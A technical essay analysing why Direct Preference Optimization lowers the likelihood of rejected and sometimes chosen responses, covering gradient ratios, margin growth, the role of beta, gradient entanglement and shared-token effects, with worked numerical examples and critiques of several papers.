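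*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a DPO training run in which the chosen log-probability first rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one falls throughout. Yan and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a small network that assigns probabilities to ten possible responses for each of four prompts. The network has only one softmax per prompt, and each prompt's best response is always the chosen one, so that response could only have become more likely if each logit were updated independently. However, the network's three layers compute the logits from shared weights, so an update for one response or prompt also changes the logits for others.

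Ma and colleagues exclude most of this coupling by assuming orthogonal gradients. They report that the measured correlation between the gradients of different logits is negative on average, and argue in an appendix that this makes matters worse for DPO because it multiplies the logit step by 1 − λ, where −λ is the average correlation. The sign appears to be wrong, because the step follows the chosen logit's gradient minus the rejected logit's, so a correlation of −λ multiplies both logit changes by 1 + λ. A negative correlation would therefore help DPO separate the two logits.

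### Token by token

Real language models have no separate logit for each response. They apply a softmax over possible next tokens at every position, and the two responses share a softmax only where their preceding text is identical. This is still the case at the first token where they differ, so the formulas with d apply directly to the chosen and rejected tokens there.

The asymmetry can be substantial there. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.90 and the rejected token 0.05, their log-probabilities change by 0.15δ and −1.85δ. The gap between them grows by 2δ whatever the probabilities are, but the chosen token contributes only 7.5% of that growth because its probability has little room left to rise.

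After that first difference, each token has its own context and its own softmax. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the exact derivative of the DPO loss with respect to each logit in the chosen response:

−β σ(−m) (1 − P) for the token that actually occurs,

+β σ(−m) P for every other token,

where P is the probability of the token in question. For the rejected response the signs are reversed. No term contains a division by a probability.

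This is why Yan and colleagues, in their Appendix B.1, found token-level gradients of the same scale. They multiply the probability-space gradient by the derivative of the response's probability with respect to the token's probability, and by the derivative of the token's probability with respect to its logit. These two derivatives supply the missing factors of p. Combining tokens into a whole response does not bring back the factor 1/p or the imbalance, despite their reservation about whole responses, because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of its token log-probabilities and its gradient is the sum of their gradients. A longer sequence adds more terms to the sum. Those terms also depend on shared weights, through which one response can affect another, but this effect is a separate mechanism from the one in the gradient ratio.

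Some difference in speed does remain at the token level. Suppose the optimizer could change the logits at each position freely. One step would then raise the log-probability of a chosen token by

δ [ (1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other tokens ],

where p is the token's own probability. The log-probability of a rejected token would fall by the same expression. The sum of squares cannot exceed (1 − p)², so the factor multiplying δ always lies between (1 − p)² and 2(1 − p)²:

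- 0.01 to 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.90,
- 0.90 to 1.81 for a token with a probability of 0.05,
- 1 to 2 for a token with a probability of one in a million.

An unlikely token therefore moves much faster than a nearly certain one, but lowering its probability below 0.05 can add little further speed. The same rule applies to chosen and rejected tokens, so when a stronger model wrote the chosen response and it contains many words the model in training would not have used, the chosen tokens move faster. Two responses sampled from the model itself will usually start training with a similar mix of likely and unlikely tokens.

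Length also affects the speed, because every token contributes. In the earlier pair, the chosen response had a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −50, so the gradient with respect to raw probability was about ten trillion times larger for the chosen response at the start of training. But if the tokens have similar probabilities, with 64 in the chosen response and 40 in the rejected one, and the logits at each position can change independently, the chosen log-probability would move only about 1.6 times as fast as the rejected one.

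### The comparison with reward models

Yan et al. and Ma et al. draw a contrast between DPO and reward-model training because they use probabilities as the variables for DPO and scores as the variables for reward models. Ma et al. also use this contrast to predict how the two kinds of training behave.

For a loss that is balanced in their sense, Theorem 2 has a second part:

Δp_i ≈ C γ p_i ( w_i p_i − Σ_j w_j p_j² ),

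where C is a constant. Compared with the formula for DPO, w_i now comes with an extra factor of p_i. If the derivatives with respect to two probabilities are equal, converting them into derivatives with respect to logits multiplies each by its own probability. (The balanced-loss formula in Theorem 1 lacks this factor as printed, but the proof of Theorem 2 uses it.) For probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, a balanced loss moves the chosen logit by an amount proportional to 0.092 and the rejected logit by one proportional to 0.0216. Equal gradients in probability space therefore mean unequal steps in the logits. A response with a log-probability of −50 would hardly receive any update, unless the loss contained some other factor to compensate.

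Ma and colleagues apply this formula to reward models, but a reward model only scores each response, and no softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If the scores could move freely, one training step would raise the chosen score and lower the rejected score by the same amount, which is the rule Theorem 1 gives for DPO's logits. By their own equations, reward-model training therefore belongs with DPO in the comparison.

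The extra factor of p_i does belong in reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, trains on responses that the model generates. A response contributes to the updates only when the model samples it, so its average contribution is multiplied by its probability.

A simulation by Ma and colleagues fits this explanation. They represented the model's probabilities and the annotators' preferences over 100 possible responses as bell curves with different centers. They plotted w_i for DPO and w_i p_i for PPO-like methods. With pairs drawn uniformly from all responses, the peaks of the DPO curve sometimes lay far from both centers, while the PPO curve was more concentrated. With pairs drawn from the model's own distribution, they describe the two curves as similar. Changing only the source of the pairs removed most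 of the difference, which would be unexpected if an imbalance in the loss were responsible.

Yan and colleagues also compared real models. They trained a reward model and a DPO model from the same 33-billion-parameter language model, Baichuan2-33B, on the same two preference datasets, and tracked how often each ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. The DPO model's accuracy fluctuated much more than the reward model's, and its improvement slowed sharply after the second epoch, which they interpret as overfitting. They attribute the difference to the 3D-properties, which do not occur in reward-model training.

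The instability may well be real, but the loss gradient cannot explain it, because the two losses have identical derivatives with respect to their scores. The scores themselves differ. A reward model typically computes one number per response with a dedicated output layer, while DPO's score is a sum of log-ratios over every token, and the weights that produce it must also keep generating text. Either difference could make DPO less stable, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

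### The best case for the probability-space reading

The probability-space analysis describes the loss correctly. The curvature that Cho and colleagues point to matters even when both log-ratios move as intended. If a model could shift only a fixed amount of probability, and the rejected response were the less likely of the two, the model would reduce the loss most by taking that amount from the rejected response.

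The larger gradient would make the rejected probability fall faster if the model's trainable parameters were the probabilities themselves, stored in a table. In the example with a chosen probability of 0.10 and a rejected probability of 0.02, gradient descent would change the rejected entry five times as much as the chosen one, before any correction to keep the total at one. Language models instead compute probabilities from logits through a softmax, and the logits don't have to sum to a fixed total.

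Chen and colleagues also argue that DPO stops promoting the chosen response once the model is confident in it. This is right for a response that is nearly certain, because in the single-softmax model the chosen response contributes a share of (1 − d)/2 to the growth of the gap, and this share goes to zero as the response's probability approaches 1. To keep promoting the chosen response, AdaDPO unbalances the log-probability gradients, which are equal in DPO.

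How much this matters depends on the length of the answers. In a multiple-choice task where each answer is a single letter, probabilities of 0.90 for the chosen answer and 0.05 for the rejected one are realistic. The gradients then differ by a factor of 18 and the speeds of the log-probabilities by a factor of 12, so the probability-space analysis is a reasonable guide. When answers are a paragraph or longer, no single response has a probability close to 1, so the probability of the chosen response as a whole can still rise a great deal.

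## Why does the rejected probability keep falling?

The rejected probability keeps falling because no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss. For a pair with one fixed label, the loss −log σ(m) shrinks whenever the margin m grows. Its derivative, −σ(−m), approaches zero but never reaches it, so gradient descent on that pair would keep widening the margin throughout training.

Houliston and colleagues are right that DPO keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already unlikely. But because the factor 1/p_l cancels, the push on the rejected log-probability is only βσ(−m), where m is the margin. With β = 0.1, the push drops from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.0000045 at a margin of 10. The rejected probability never stops falling, but it falls more and more slowly. The word "runaway" therefore fits only in part, because in a runaway process the push gets stronger.

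### Which models minimize the loss

The loss approaches zero only if the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grows without limit relative to the same ratio under the reference model. Cho and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the rejected probability approaches zero and the chosen probability stays above zero, whatever its value.

Suppose both responses start at a log-probability of −50, β is 0.1, and the rejected response falls to −150. If the chosen response stays at −50, the margin is 10 and the loss is 0.00005. If the chosen response falls to −70, which makes it almost 500 million times less likely, the margin is still 8 and the loss is 0.0003. Both losses are close to zero, so DPO barely penalizes the drop in the chosen response.

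Fisch, Zayats and colleagues prove this for a whole dataset in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that every response has its own free parameter. The loss then approaches its lowest value exactly when the rejected responses lose all their probability and every chosen response keeps some. The rest of the probability can go to any other response, including text that never appears in the data. The result holds for every positive β, which affects how quickly the optimizer approaches such a solution but not where it ends up.

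We can't tell from a list of minimizers which one training approaches, though. In the setting of Fisch and colleagues, as in the single-softmax model, each gradient step raises only the chosen logits and lowers only the rejected ones. Training that starts from the reference model would therefore move all the probability onto the chosen responses, which is the best possible outcome. A model can move toward the bad minimizers only if its responses share weights, as they do in any real language model.

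### How a single label becomes a certain preference

DPO was supposed to keep the model near its reference, with β as the strength of the penalty for leaving it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show why this penalty fails when a preference is certain. In the best solution of the RLHF problem, the two probabilities satisfy

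p_l / p_w = (q_l / q_w) · e^(−(r_w − r_l)/β),

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. If judges prefer y_w every single time, the Bradley–Terry model can only represent this with an infinite difference in reward. The right-hand side is then zero for any β, however large.

Few real preferences are that certain, but a small sample can easily make them look so. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time. Three independent judges would be unanimous in 52% of cases, and with only one judge the preference would always look certain. According to Fisch and colleagues, many practical datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, while the model has billions of parameters with which to fit them.

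Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible responses, a, b and c, and no prompt. In their data, a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, once each. They trained a softmax over three logits for 18,000 steps and repeated the run with ten random seeds. DPO ended up always picking a, at every regularization strength they tried. Response b lost all its probability too, although it was chosen in one of the three pairs.

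They also state that DPO sends a response's probability to zero if it never wins a comparison, and they expect this to be common in real data. Their example dataset doesn't quite support the claim, because the response appears in no pair, so the DPO loss has no gradient with respect to its logit. The claim does hold for a response that has lost at least once and never won, which describes most rejected responses in a preference dataset.

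Reward models have the same problem in principle, since they minimize the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the consequences because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit. The rewards stay finite, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model still constrains the policy. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this unintended protection.

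### How fast the margin grows

The speed of the fall follows from the parameter gradient, at least for a single pair. Treat training as continuous, so that the weights move at a rate of βσ(−m)(g_w − g_l). The margin changes by β(g_w − g_l) for each unit of movement in the weights, which gives

dm/dt = β² G σ(−m) = β² G / (1 + e^m),

where G is the squared length of g_w − g_l. If G stays constant, the equation has an exact solution for a margin that starts at zero:

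m + e^m − 1 = β² G t.

When the margin m is large, the exponential dominates the left-hand side and m is close to log(β² G t), so the margin grows logarithmically with training time. In the table, T is β² G t, and the gap is the difference between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, measured in nats (natural-log units).

| Training time T | Margin | Gradient weight | Loss | Gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
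| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 22 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 92 |

In the later rows, ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the margin, or 23 nats to the gap. If the two responses contribute equally, as the single-softmax model predicts for long responses, the rejected probability falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2β)), which is T^−5 at β = 0.1. Doubling the training time then makes the rejected response 32 times less likely, which is a drop of only 3.5 nats spread over all of its tokens.

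This result is familiar in statistics. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. For such data, some direction in weight space raises the margin of every example. Moving in that direction always lowers the loss, so the gradient is never zero. The researchers prove that the weights grow like log t while the loss falls like 1/t, which matches the table.

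Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the theorem to DPO. They replace the language model with its linear approximation around the starting point. Each pair then becomes one data point with the feature vector β(g_w − g_l), and DPO becomes ordinary logistic regression. They assume that the pairs are separable, which is plausible for a model with billions of weights and tens of thousands of pairs. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, a direction that raises every margin must exist.

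With many pairs, a rejected response's probability can also keep falling after its own pair has stopped contributing. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) shows that training on one pair changes the margin of another, and that the effect is large when their embeddings (the model's internal representations of them) are highly correlated. Sasaki and Sato measured how unevenly the pairs contribute by adding up each pair's gradient weight over training. For GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total at first and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. Late in training, a minority of hard pairs drives most of the updates, and these updates change model parameters that all the other pairs depend on.

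The margin grows logarithmically under plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or a variant, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the gradients of all pairs shrink together, this division partly restores the step size, and the margin can grow much faster than in the table. Azar and colleagues used Adam in their experiments, which may be one reason DPO reached its extreme solutions within 18,000 steps. Learning rates that decay toward zero, which are common for language models, slow the margin's growth.

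### The role of β

A pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the margin reaches log 3, or about 1.1. How far the log-ratios must separate before that happens depends entirely on β:

| β | Gap at which the gradient weight has halved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 nats |
| 0.1 | 11 nats |
| 0.01 | 110 nats |

If a 100-token rejected response accounts for half of the gap, the response's average log-probability per token has dropped by only 0.0055 at β = 1, but by 0.55 at β = 0.01, when the gradient weight has halved. The larger drop makes a typical token little more than half as likely as before. A model trained with β = 0.01 can therefore move far from its reference before the loss noticeably slows it down.

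With a smaller β, the weight also takes longer to halve. Under plain gradient descent with a constant G, it halves at t = 3.1/(β² G), so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the gap at that point ten times wider but the wait a hundred times longer. In a short run, the smaller β would therefore produce less movement. Adam mostly cancels the constant factor β in front of the gradient when it rescales its steps, so the early speed is similar for both values. The smaller β then lets the model drift further, as one would expect from a weaker penalty, because the shrinking weight slows the updates later.

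### A ceiling for one response and no floor for the other

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the chosen log-probability cannot rise above 0, but the rejected log-probability can fall without limit. If training continues long enough, nearly all further growth of the margin must therefore come from the fall in the rejected log-probability.

This asymmetry is the sound part of Cho and colleagues' argument, because the ceiling exists in any coordinates, including the log-probabilities that the loss treats equally. They also invoke the concavity of the logarithm, but that matters only for an optimizer that moves probabilities directly.

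Whether a model gets near the ceiling depends on the chosen response's starting probability. In the example by Cho and colleagues, the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, so raising the chosen probability to 1 would add only 0.92 nats to the gap. With answers this short, almost all of the gap has to come from the rejected response. To bring the gradient weight down to 0.25 at β = 0.1, the rejected probability would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.000004, adding the other 10 nats.

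Long responses are very different. The next table gives the largest margin the chosen response could produce alone, with the rejected response's probability held at its reference value and β = 0.1.

| Chosen log-probability at the start | Largest possible margin | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −0.92 (probability 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| −50 | 5 | 0.007 |
| −300 | 30 | 10^−13 |

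A chosen response that starts at a log-probability of −50 can rise enough to reduce the loss by 99%, even if the rejected response's probability doesn't fall. With β = 0.01, the same 50-nat rise would produce a margin of only 0.5, so the log-probability ceiling of zero can matter for long responses when β is very small.

In practice, a model should not push the chosen response's log-probability close to 0, because it would then recite that answer word for word. The log-probability can still rise a lot before that happens. If a 40-token chosen response starts at −50 and its average token rises from a probability of 0.287 to 0.5, the response gains 22 nats. At β = 0.1, this gain alone reduces the gradient weight to about 0.1.

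So for long responses, the 100% ceiling cannot be holding back the chosen probability in ordinary training. The ceiling could make that probability level off, but not fall. Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with DPO for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and the chosen log-probability fell. When they added a supervised term for the chosen responses to the same setup, the chosen probability rose toward 100%, which shows that it had room to rise when DPO lowered it.

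### What would stop the fall

Disagreement among judges gives the loss a finite minimum. Suppose a fraction a of the labels for a pair favor y_w and the rest favor y_l. The average loss is

−a log σ(m) − (1 − a) log σ(−m),

and its derivative is zero when σ(m) = a, that is, at m = log(a/(1 − a)). The best gap is this margin divided by β.

| Share of labels that agree | Best margin | Best gap at β = 0.1 |
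|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4 nats |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11 nats |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22 nats |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46 nats |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

This is how the Bradley–Terry model should work, with stronger preferences producing wider margins. A developer could get the same effect from single labels by treating each one as, say, 90% reliable. Contradictions between different pairs can also limit the margins. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the three margins must add up to zero, and the loss is lowest when all of them are zero. But contradictory labels on pairs that are merely similar limit the margins less, because a large model can learn each pair separately.

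The IPO loss has a finite target. In Azar and colleagues' simplest example, there are two responses, the first always wins, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. DPO drives the first response's probability to 1 at any regularization strength, while IPO stops at σ(0.5/τ), where τ is its regularization strength. This gives a probability of 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.993 for τ = 0.1. Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation also sets a finite target, because it trains the model to match the difference between two scores from a separate reward model.

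However, a finite target limits only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so both log-probabilities can still fall by the same amount without changing IPO's loss. They can also fall this way without moving away from the best gaps in the table above.

Fisch and colleagues also propose a remedy that acts on the probabilities themselves. They add a penalty to the DPO loss for moving away from the reference model, with strength γ. In their simplified analysis, the penalty pulls the log-probabilities of both responses upward with a constant force of γ. DPO pushes the rejected one down with a force of βσ(−m), which fades as the margin grows, so even a weak counterforce eventually matches it. The two balance at

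m = log(β/γ − 1),

provided that γ is smaller than β. Their experiments raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training. With β = 0.1, these values would stop the gap at 69 and 22 nats.

None of these limits would do much in a short run. In the earlier example, the rejected response had become 22,000 times less likely at a margin of only 0.8, which is below the best margin for 75% agreement and well below the points where the penalty would take effect. The rejected probability keeps falling because the loss has no minimum, but it can fall a long way before any reasonable minimum would have stopped it.

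Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as the standard protection against this kind of overfitting. Its effect is modest when the gap grows logarithmically, since halving the length of a long run narrows the gap by only about 7 nats at β = 0.1. Using a toy model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues find another problem with early stopping. The chosen response loses probability sooner when it is very similar to the rejected one, so a run short enough to protect similar pairs may end before the model has learned the others.

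## How can the margin grow while both likelihoods fall?

The likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses depend on the same model weights, so a DPO step that lowers the rejected likelihood can also lower the chosen one. If this side effect is larger than the step's direct increase to the chosen likelihood, both likelihoods fall. The margin still grows because the rejected likelihood falls further.

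Training on a single pair can't lower both likelihoods in the single-softmax model, where every response has its own logit. In a real model, whether both fall depends on the lengths of the gradients g_w and g_l and how closely their directions agree.

### One step on one pair

With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent moves the weights by

Δθ = ηβσ(−m) (g_w − g_l).

If the step is small, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with Δθ. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly similar directions.) In units of ηβσ(−m), the changes are:

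- chosen log-probability: |g_w|² − g_w·g_l
- rejected log-probability: −(|g_l|² − g_w·g_l)
- chosen minus rejected: |g_w|² − 2 g_w·g_l + |g_l|² = |g_w − g_l|²

The last line is a squared length, so it is never negative. A small step on a pair therefore never narrows that pair's margin, but the chosen log-probability can still fall or the rejected one can rise.

In the first line, |g_w|² is the direct push on the chosen response and g_w·g_l is the side effect of pushing the rejected one down. The chosen response falls exactly when g_w·g_l exceeds |g_w|². A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so this requires |g_l| to exceed |g_w|. Likewise, the rejected response rises exactly when g_w·g_l exceeds |g_l|², which requires |g_w| to exceed |g_l|. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows with a pair of bounds that the response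 with the longer gradient always moves in the intended direction, so only the other one can move the wrong way.

This can happen in a model with only two weights. Let g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). Then g_w·g_l is 2, |g_w|² is 1 and |g_l|² is 5, so the chosen log-probability changes by −1, the rejected one by −3, and their difference by +2. Increasing the first weight would raise both log-probabilities, but it would raise the rejected one twice as much, so DPO decreases that weight. If we swap the two vectors, the chosen log-probability changes by +3 and the rejected one by +1, so both responses become more likely and the difference again grows by 2.

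Yuan and colleagues derived this condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They call the underlying effect gradient entanglement because the change in each log-probability depends on the gradient of the other.

The guarantee about the margin holds for log-probabilities but not for probabilities. Jian and colleagues write the same update in terms of probabilities, which multiplies the chosen response's change by p_w and the rejected response's by p_l. They claim as a corollary that a DPO step never narrows the gap between the two probabilities, which is wrong when the gradients overlap. With the vectors above and probabilities of 0.10 for the chosen response and 0.02 for the rejected one, the chosen probability falls by 0.10 units and the rejected one by 0.06, so the gap between the probabilities narrows while the gap between their logarithms widens.

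The condition is easier to apply in terms of the cosine of the angle between the gradients, g_w·g_l / (|g_w| |g_l|). When the cosine is positive, the chosen response's probability falls if |g_l|/|g_w| exceeds 1 divided by the cosine. The rejected gradient must be more than five times as long as the chosen one at a cosine of 0.2, but only about 18% longer at 0.85. If the cosine is zero or negative, the chosen probability rises and the rejected one falls, whatever the gradients' lengths.

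### Two models, two directions

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the TL;DR summaries with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10^−6, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. They updated only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen model, so g_w and g_l here are gradients with respect to the adapters.

The margin grew in both the Mistral and Llama runs. Averaged over held-out pairs, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both tended to rise for Mistral, especially toward the end of about 5,000 steps, and both tended to fall for Llama. Within each run, the two also moved up and down together from one measurement to the next. Yuan and colleagues report similar joint movements for other models, including Gemma 2 9B, and on the UltraFeedback dataset. Elsewhere they describe DPO as tending to lower both log-probabilities, which fits their Llama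 run better than their Mistral run.

The measured cosines suggest why the two models could differ. Yuan and colleagues plot cosines of roughly 0.80 to 0.90 between the chosen and rejected gradients for both models on TL;DR. The table shows what one step would do at a cosine of 0.85, in units of ηβσ(−m)|g_w|².

| Rejected ÷ chosen gradient length | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Difference |
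|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.28 |
| 1.0 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| 1.1 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.34 |
| 1.3 | −0.11 | −0.59 | +0.48 |
| 2.0 | −0.70 | −2.30 | +1.60 |

At this cosine, the chosen likelihood rises and the rejected one falls, as intended, only if the ratio of their gradient lengths is between 0.85 and 1.18. Outside that narrow range, a fairly small difference in gradient length determines whether both likelihoods rise or both fall. Yuan and colleagues say that the rejected gradient was often longer in their experiments, which makes both likelihoods more likely to fall.

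### Why one gradient is longer than the other

A token contributes more to the gradient of its response when the model finds it surprising. If there are only two possible tokens, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has the entries 1 − p and −(1 − p), so its length is √2 (1 − p):

| Probability of the token | Length of its logit gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 |
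| 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 |

In a real vocabulary the gradients can be somewhat shorter, but the gradient for a token with a probability of 0.1 is still about nine times as long as for one with a probability of 0.9, if the remaining probability is spread similarly. As the gradient passes back through the network, the chain rule multiplies it by further factors. For the output layer's weights, that factor is the length of the hidden state, the vector from which the layer computes the logits.

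Training can make the chosen and rejected gradients differ in length even if they start out equal. Suppose a chosen token and a rejected token, in separate contexts with two options each, both start at a probability of 0.5. Once training has moved them to 0.6 and 0.4, their gradients have lengths of 0.57 and 0.85. The rejected gradient is now 1.5 times as long, so the chosen response's likelihood falls if the cosine between the two gradients is above 0.67.

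Jian and colleagues found results that fit this pattern when they tracked |g_w|² − g_w·g_l and g_w·g_l − |g_l|² while training Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct with DPO. The first expression, for the chosen response, was positive at first and later turned negative, and the chosen log-probability rose and then fell accordingly. The second, for the rejected response, stayed negative throughout. Tracking these expressions checks the condition more directly than plotting likelihoods does, but this measurement covers only one small model.

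Response length also matters. The size of the sum of a response's token gradients grows with the square root of the number of tokens if the gradients are unrelated, and in proportion to that number if they all point the same way. A 64-token rejected response would then have a gradient between 1.26 and 1.6 times as large as that of a 40-token chosen response with similar tokens. If the cosine between the two gradients were 0.85, even a ratio of 1.26 would make the chosen response's likelihood fall.

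Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, provide a case in which the rejected response is always longer. They train reasoning models to produce shorter solutions. The chosen response is a short, correct solution. A correct solution counts as rejected only if it has at least 1.5 times as many tokens and five more reasoning steps, and an incorrect one must also be longer than the chosen solution. The pairs also overlap a lot, because Pan and colleagues found equivalent intermediate steps in chosen and rejected solutions. They followed 1,000 pairs during training:

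| Movement under DPO | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both log-probabilities fall | 75.4% |
| Both rise | 21.2% |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 3.4% |

Joint falls predominated, as one would expect when rejected responses are long and overlap with the chosen ones. But Pan and colleagues counted how often likelihoods rose or fell and did not report the dot products or gradient lengths for these pairs, so the figures don't test the condition itself. In a fifth of the pairs, both responses became more likely although the rejected one was longer, so length was not the only influence. With SimPO, which normalizes for length, the share of pairs that separated rose to 14.4%. Differences in length may therefore explain part of the problem, though SimPO also differs from DPO in having no reference model.

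### When shared text lowers the chosen response

Overlap between the gradients isn't enough to make the chosen response fall. Suppose both gradients contain a common part c, which has k times the weight in the rejected gradient, and each also has a part of its own:

g_w = c + a and g_l = kc + b.

If a, b and c are at right angles to each other, the chosen log-probability changes by

|a|² − (k − 1)|c|².

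When k is 1, the common part cancels out of g_w − g_l, so the chosen response's likelihood rises however large the overlap is. It falls only if the common part has more weight in the rejected gradient than in the chosen one and the effect of that extra weight exceeds |a|², the contribution from the part unique to the chosen response.

A token that appears in both responses can produce such a common part. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the same one comes next in both responses. The model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the chosen text and 0.6 after the rejected text. The gradients of its log-probability with respect to the two logits are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.4), so k is 4. If the same parameters control the logits in both contexts, the chosen log-probability at this position changes by −0.06 and the rejected one by −0.24. DPO lowers the shared token's logit because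 doing so reduces the rejected log-probability more than the chosen one.

At the first position where the responses differ, the chosen token's log-probability rises, as in the single-softmax model. If the two competing tokens are equally likely, the gain is 1. About 17 later tokens like the shared one above would cancel this gain, assuming the positions don't affect each other.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this for two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle. After one DPO step, the chosen log-probability stays about the same at every position before that token, rises at the token itself and falls at every position after it. The longer the identical ending, the larger the total fall. (The formula for the rise has a sign error in the main text, but the appendix gives it correctly.)

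The theorem depends on an assumption from earlier work by Pal and colleagues. Each shared token must be at least as likely after the chosen text as after the rejected text, and every alternative token at most as likely. If we swap the probabilities in the example, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.24 and the rejected one by 0.06, so the direction of movement depends on the assumption. The assumption is plausible when the rejected response is a worked solution with an error in the middle, since the correct next line is less likely after a mistake. There is little reason to expect it to hold for two equally natural wordings of the same answer.

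The wrong answers that most closely resemble the right one are the most likely to have this kind of overlap. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. A wrong program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in its main operation. Another wrong program finds the largest number but never returns anything below zero, so it shares the main operation and differs only in a detail.

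At the other extreme, the rejected response has almost nothing in common with the chosen one. If g_w·g_l is close to zero, the chosen log-probability changes by |g_w|², just as in supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, apart from the gradient weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* includes an experiment close to this case, in which gibberish of matching length replaced the rejected programs. At 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the resulting models performed about as well as models given further supervised training on the chosen responses. At 7 billion, they performed somewhat better. This support is indirect because the experiment compared scores on programming problems, not likelihoods.

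### A test with sentiment labels

Yuan and colleagues ran a small experiment on the role of shared tokens. Each prompt was a positive or negative tweet. The chosen response named the correct sentiment and the rejected one named the opposite. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the task, then trained it with DPO on separate datasets that varied how much identical text followed the label in both responses.

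| Format of the chosen response | Cosine between g_w and g_l | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive." | Soon negative | Rises |
| "Positive sentiment." | Positive | Falls |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Positive and higher | Falls further |

For the one-word format, theory predicts that the chosen log-probability rises. Suppose only the output layer can change and the model considers M tokens equally likely. The dot product of the chosen and rejected gradients is then −|h|²/M, where h is the hidden state, and each gradient's squared length is (M − 1)|h|²/M. The chosen log-probability therefore changes by +|h|² and the rejected one by −|h|². Assuming equal probabilities only simplifies the formula, because the single-softmax result holds for any two competing tokens.

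In another dataset, the responses also had identical text before the label. Yuan and colleagues compared the gradients token by token for one example from it. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine similarity, while the identical tokens had much higher similarities, some close to 1. This supports the idea that the contrasting tokens push the two responses' likelihoods apart, while the shared text makes them rise or fall together.

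However, the experiment doesn't confirm the exact condition. In the April 2025 revision of their paper, Yuan and colleagues report that g_w·g_l did not exceed |g_w|² in the two formats with a suffix. By the first-order equations, the chosen response's likelihood should have risen in those formats, but it fell. The cosines in their plot range from about −0.2 to 0.4, and at a cosine of 0.4 the rejected gradient would have to be more than 2.5 times as long as the chosen one for the condition to hold.

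Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. The equations also leave out other pairs and the optimizer, either of which could be responsible. The results therefore support a link between shared text and falling likelihoods, but they don't show that the one-pair condition predicts when the fall begins.

### Does the chosen gradient vanish?

Yan and colleagues (Corollary 3) and Xiao and colleagues offer a competing explanation based on the probability-space gradient. They argue that the gradient on the chosen response becomes too small to counteract the effect of the gradient on the rejected one.

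The pull through shared tokens is real and appears in the equations as the term g_w·g_l. But this account also requires the chosen half of the update to fade relative to the rejected half, which doesn't happen because both halves have the same gradient weight. That weight affects how fast the chosen response's likelihood changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

The vanishing-gradient account can explain why both likelihoods fall only if the chosen and rejected gradients, g_w and g_l, also overlap and g_l is longer than g_w. Neither condition follows from a small rejected probability. The factor 1/p cancels in the logit gradient, so the gradient for an already unlikely token hardly lengthens as its probability falls further.

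The sentiment experiment helps separate the two explanations. DPO uses the same loss for all the formats, and its probability-space gradient ratio falls in the same way as the margin grows. If a low ratio were enough to lower the chosen response's likelihood, that likelihood should fall in the one-word format too. Instead it rises, and it falls only when identical text follows the label. A dominant push against the rejected response also can't explain why that response became more likely in the Mistral run on TL;DR.

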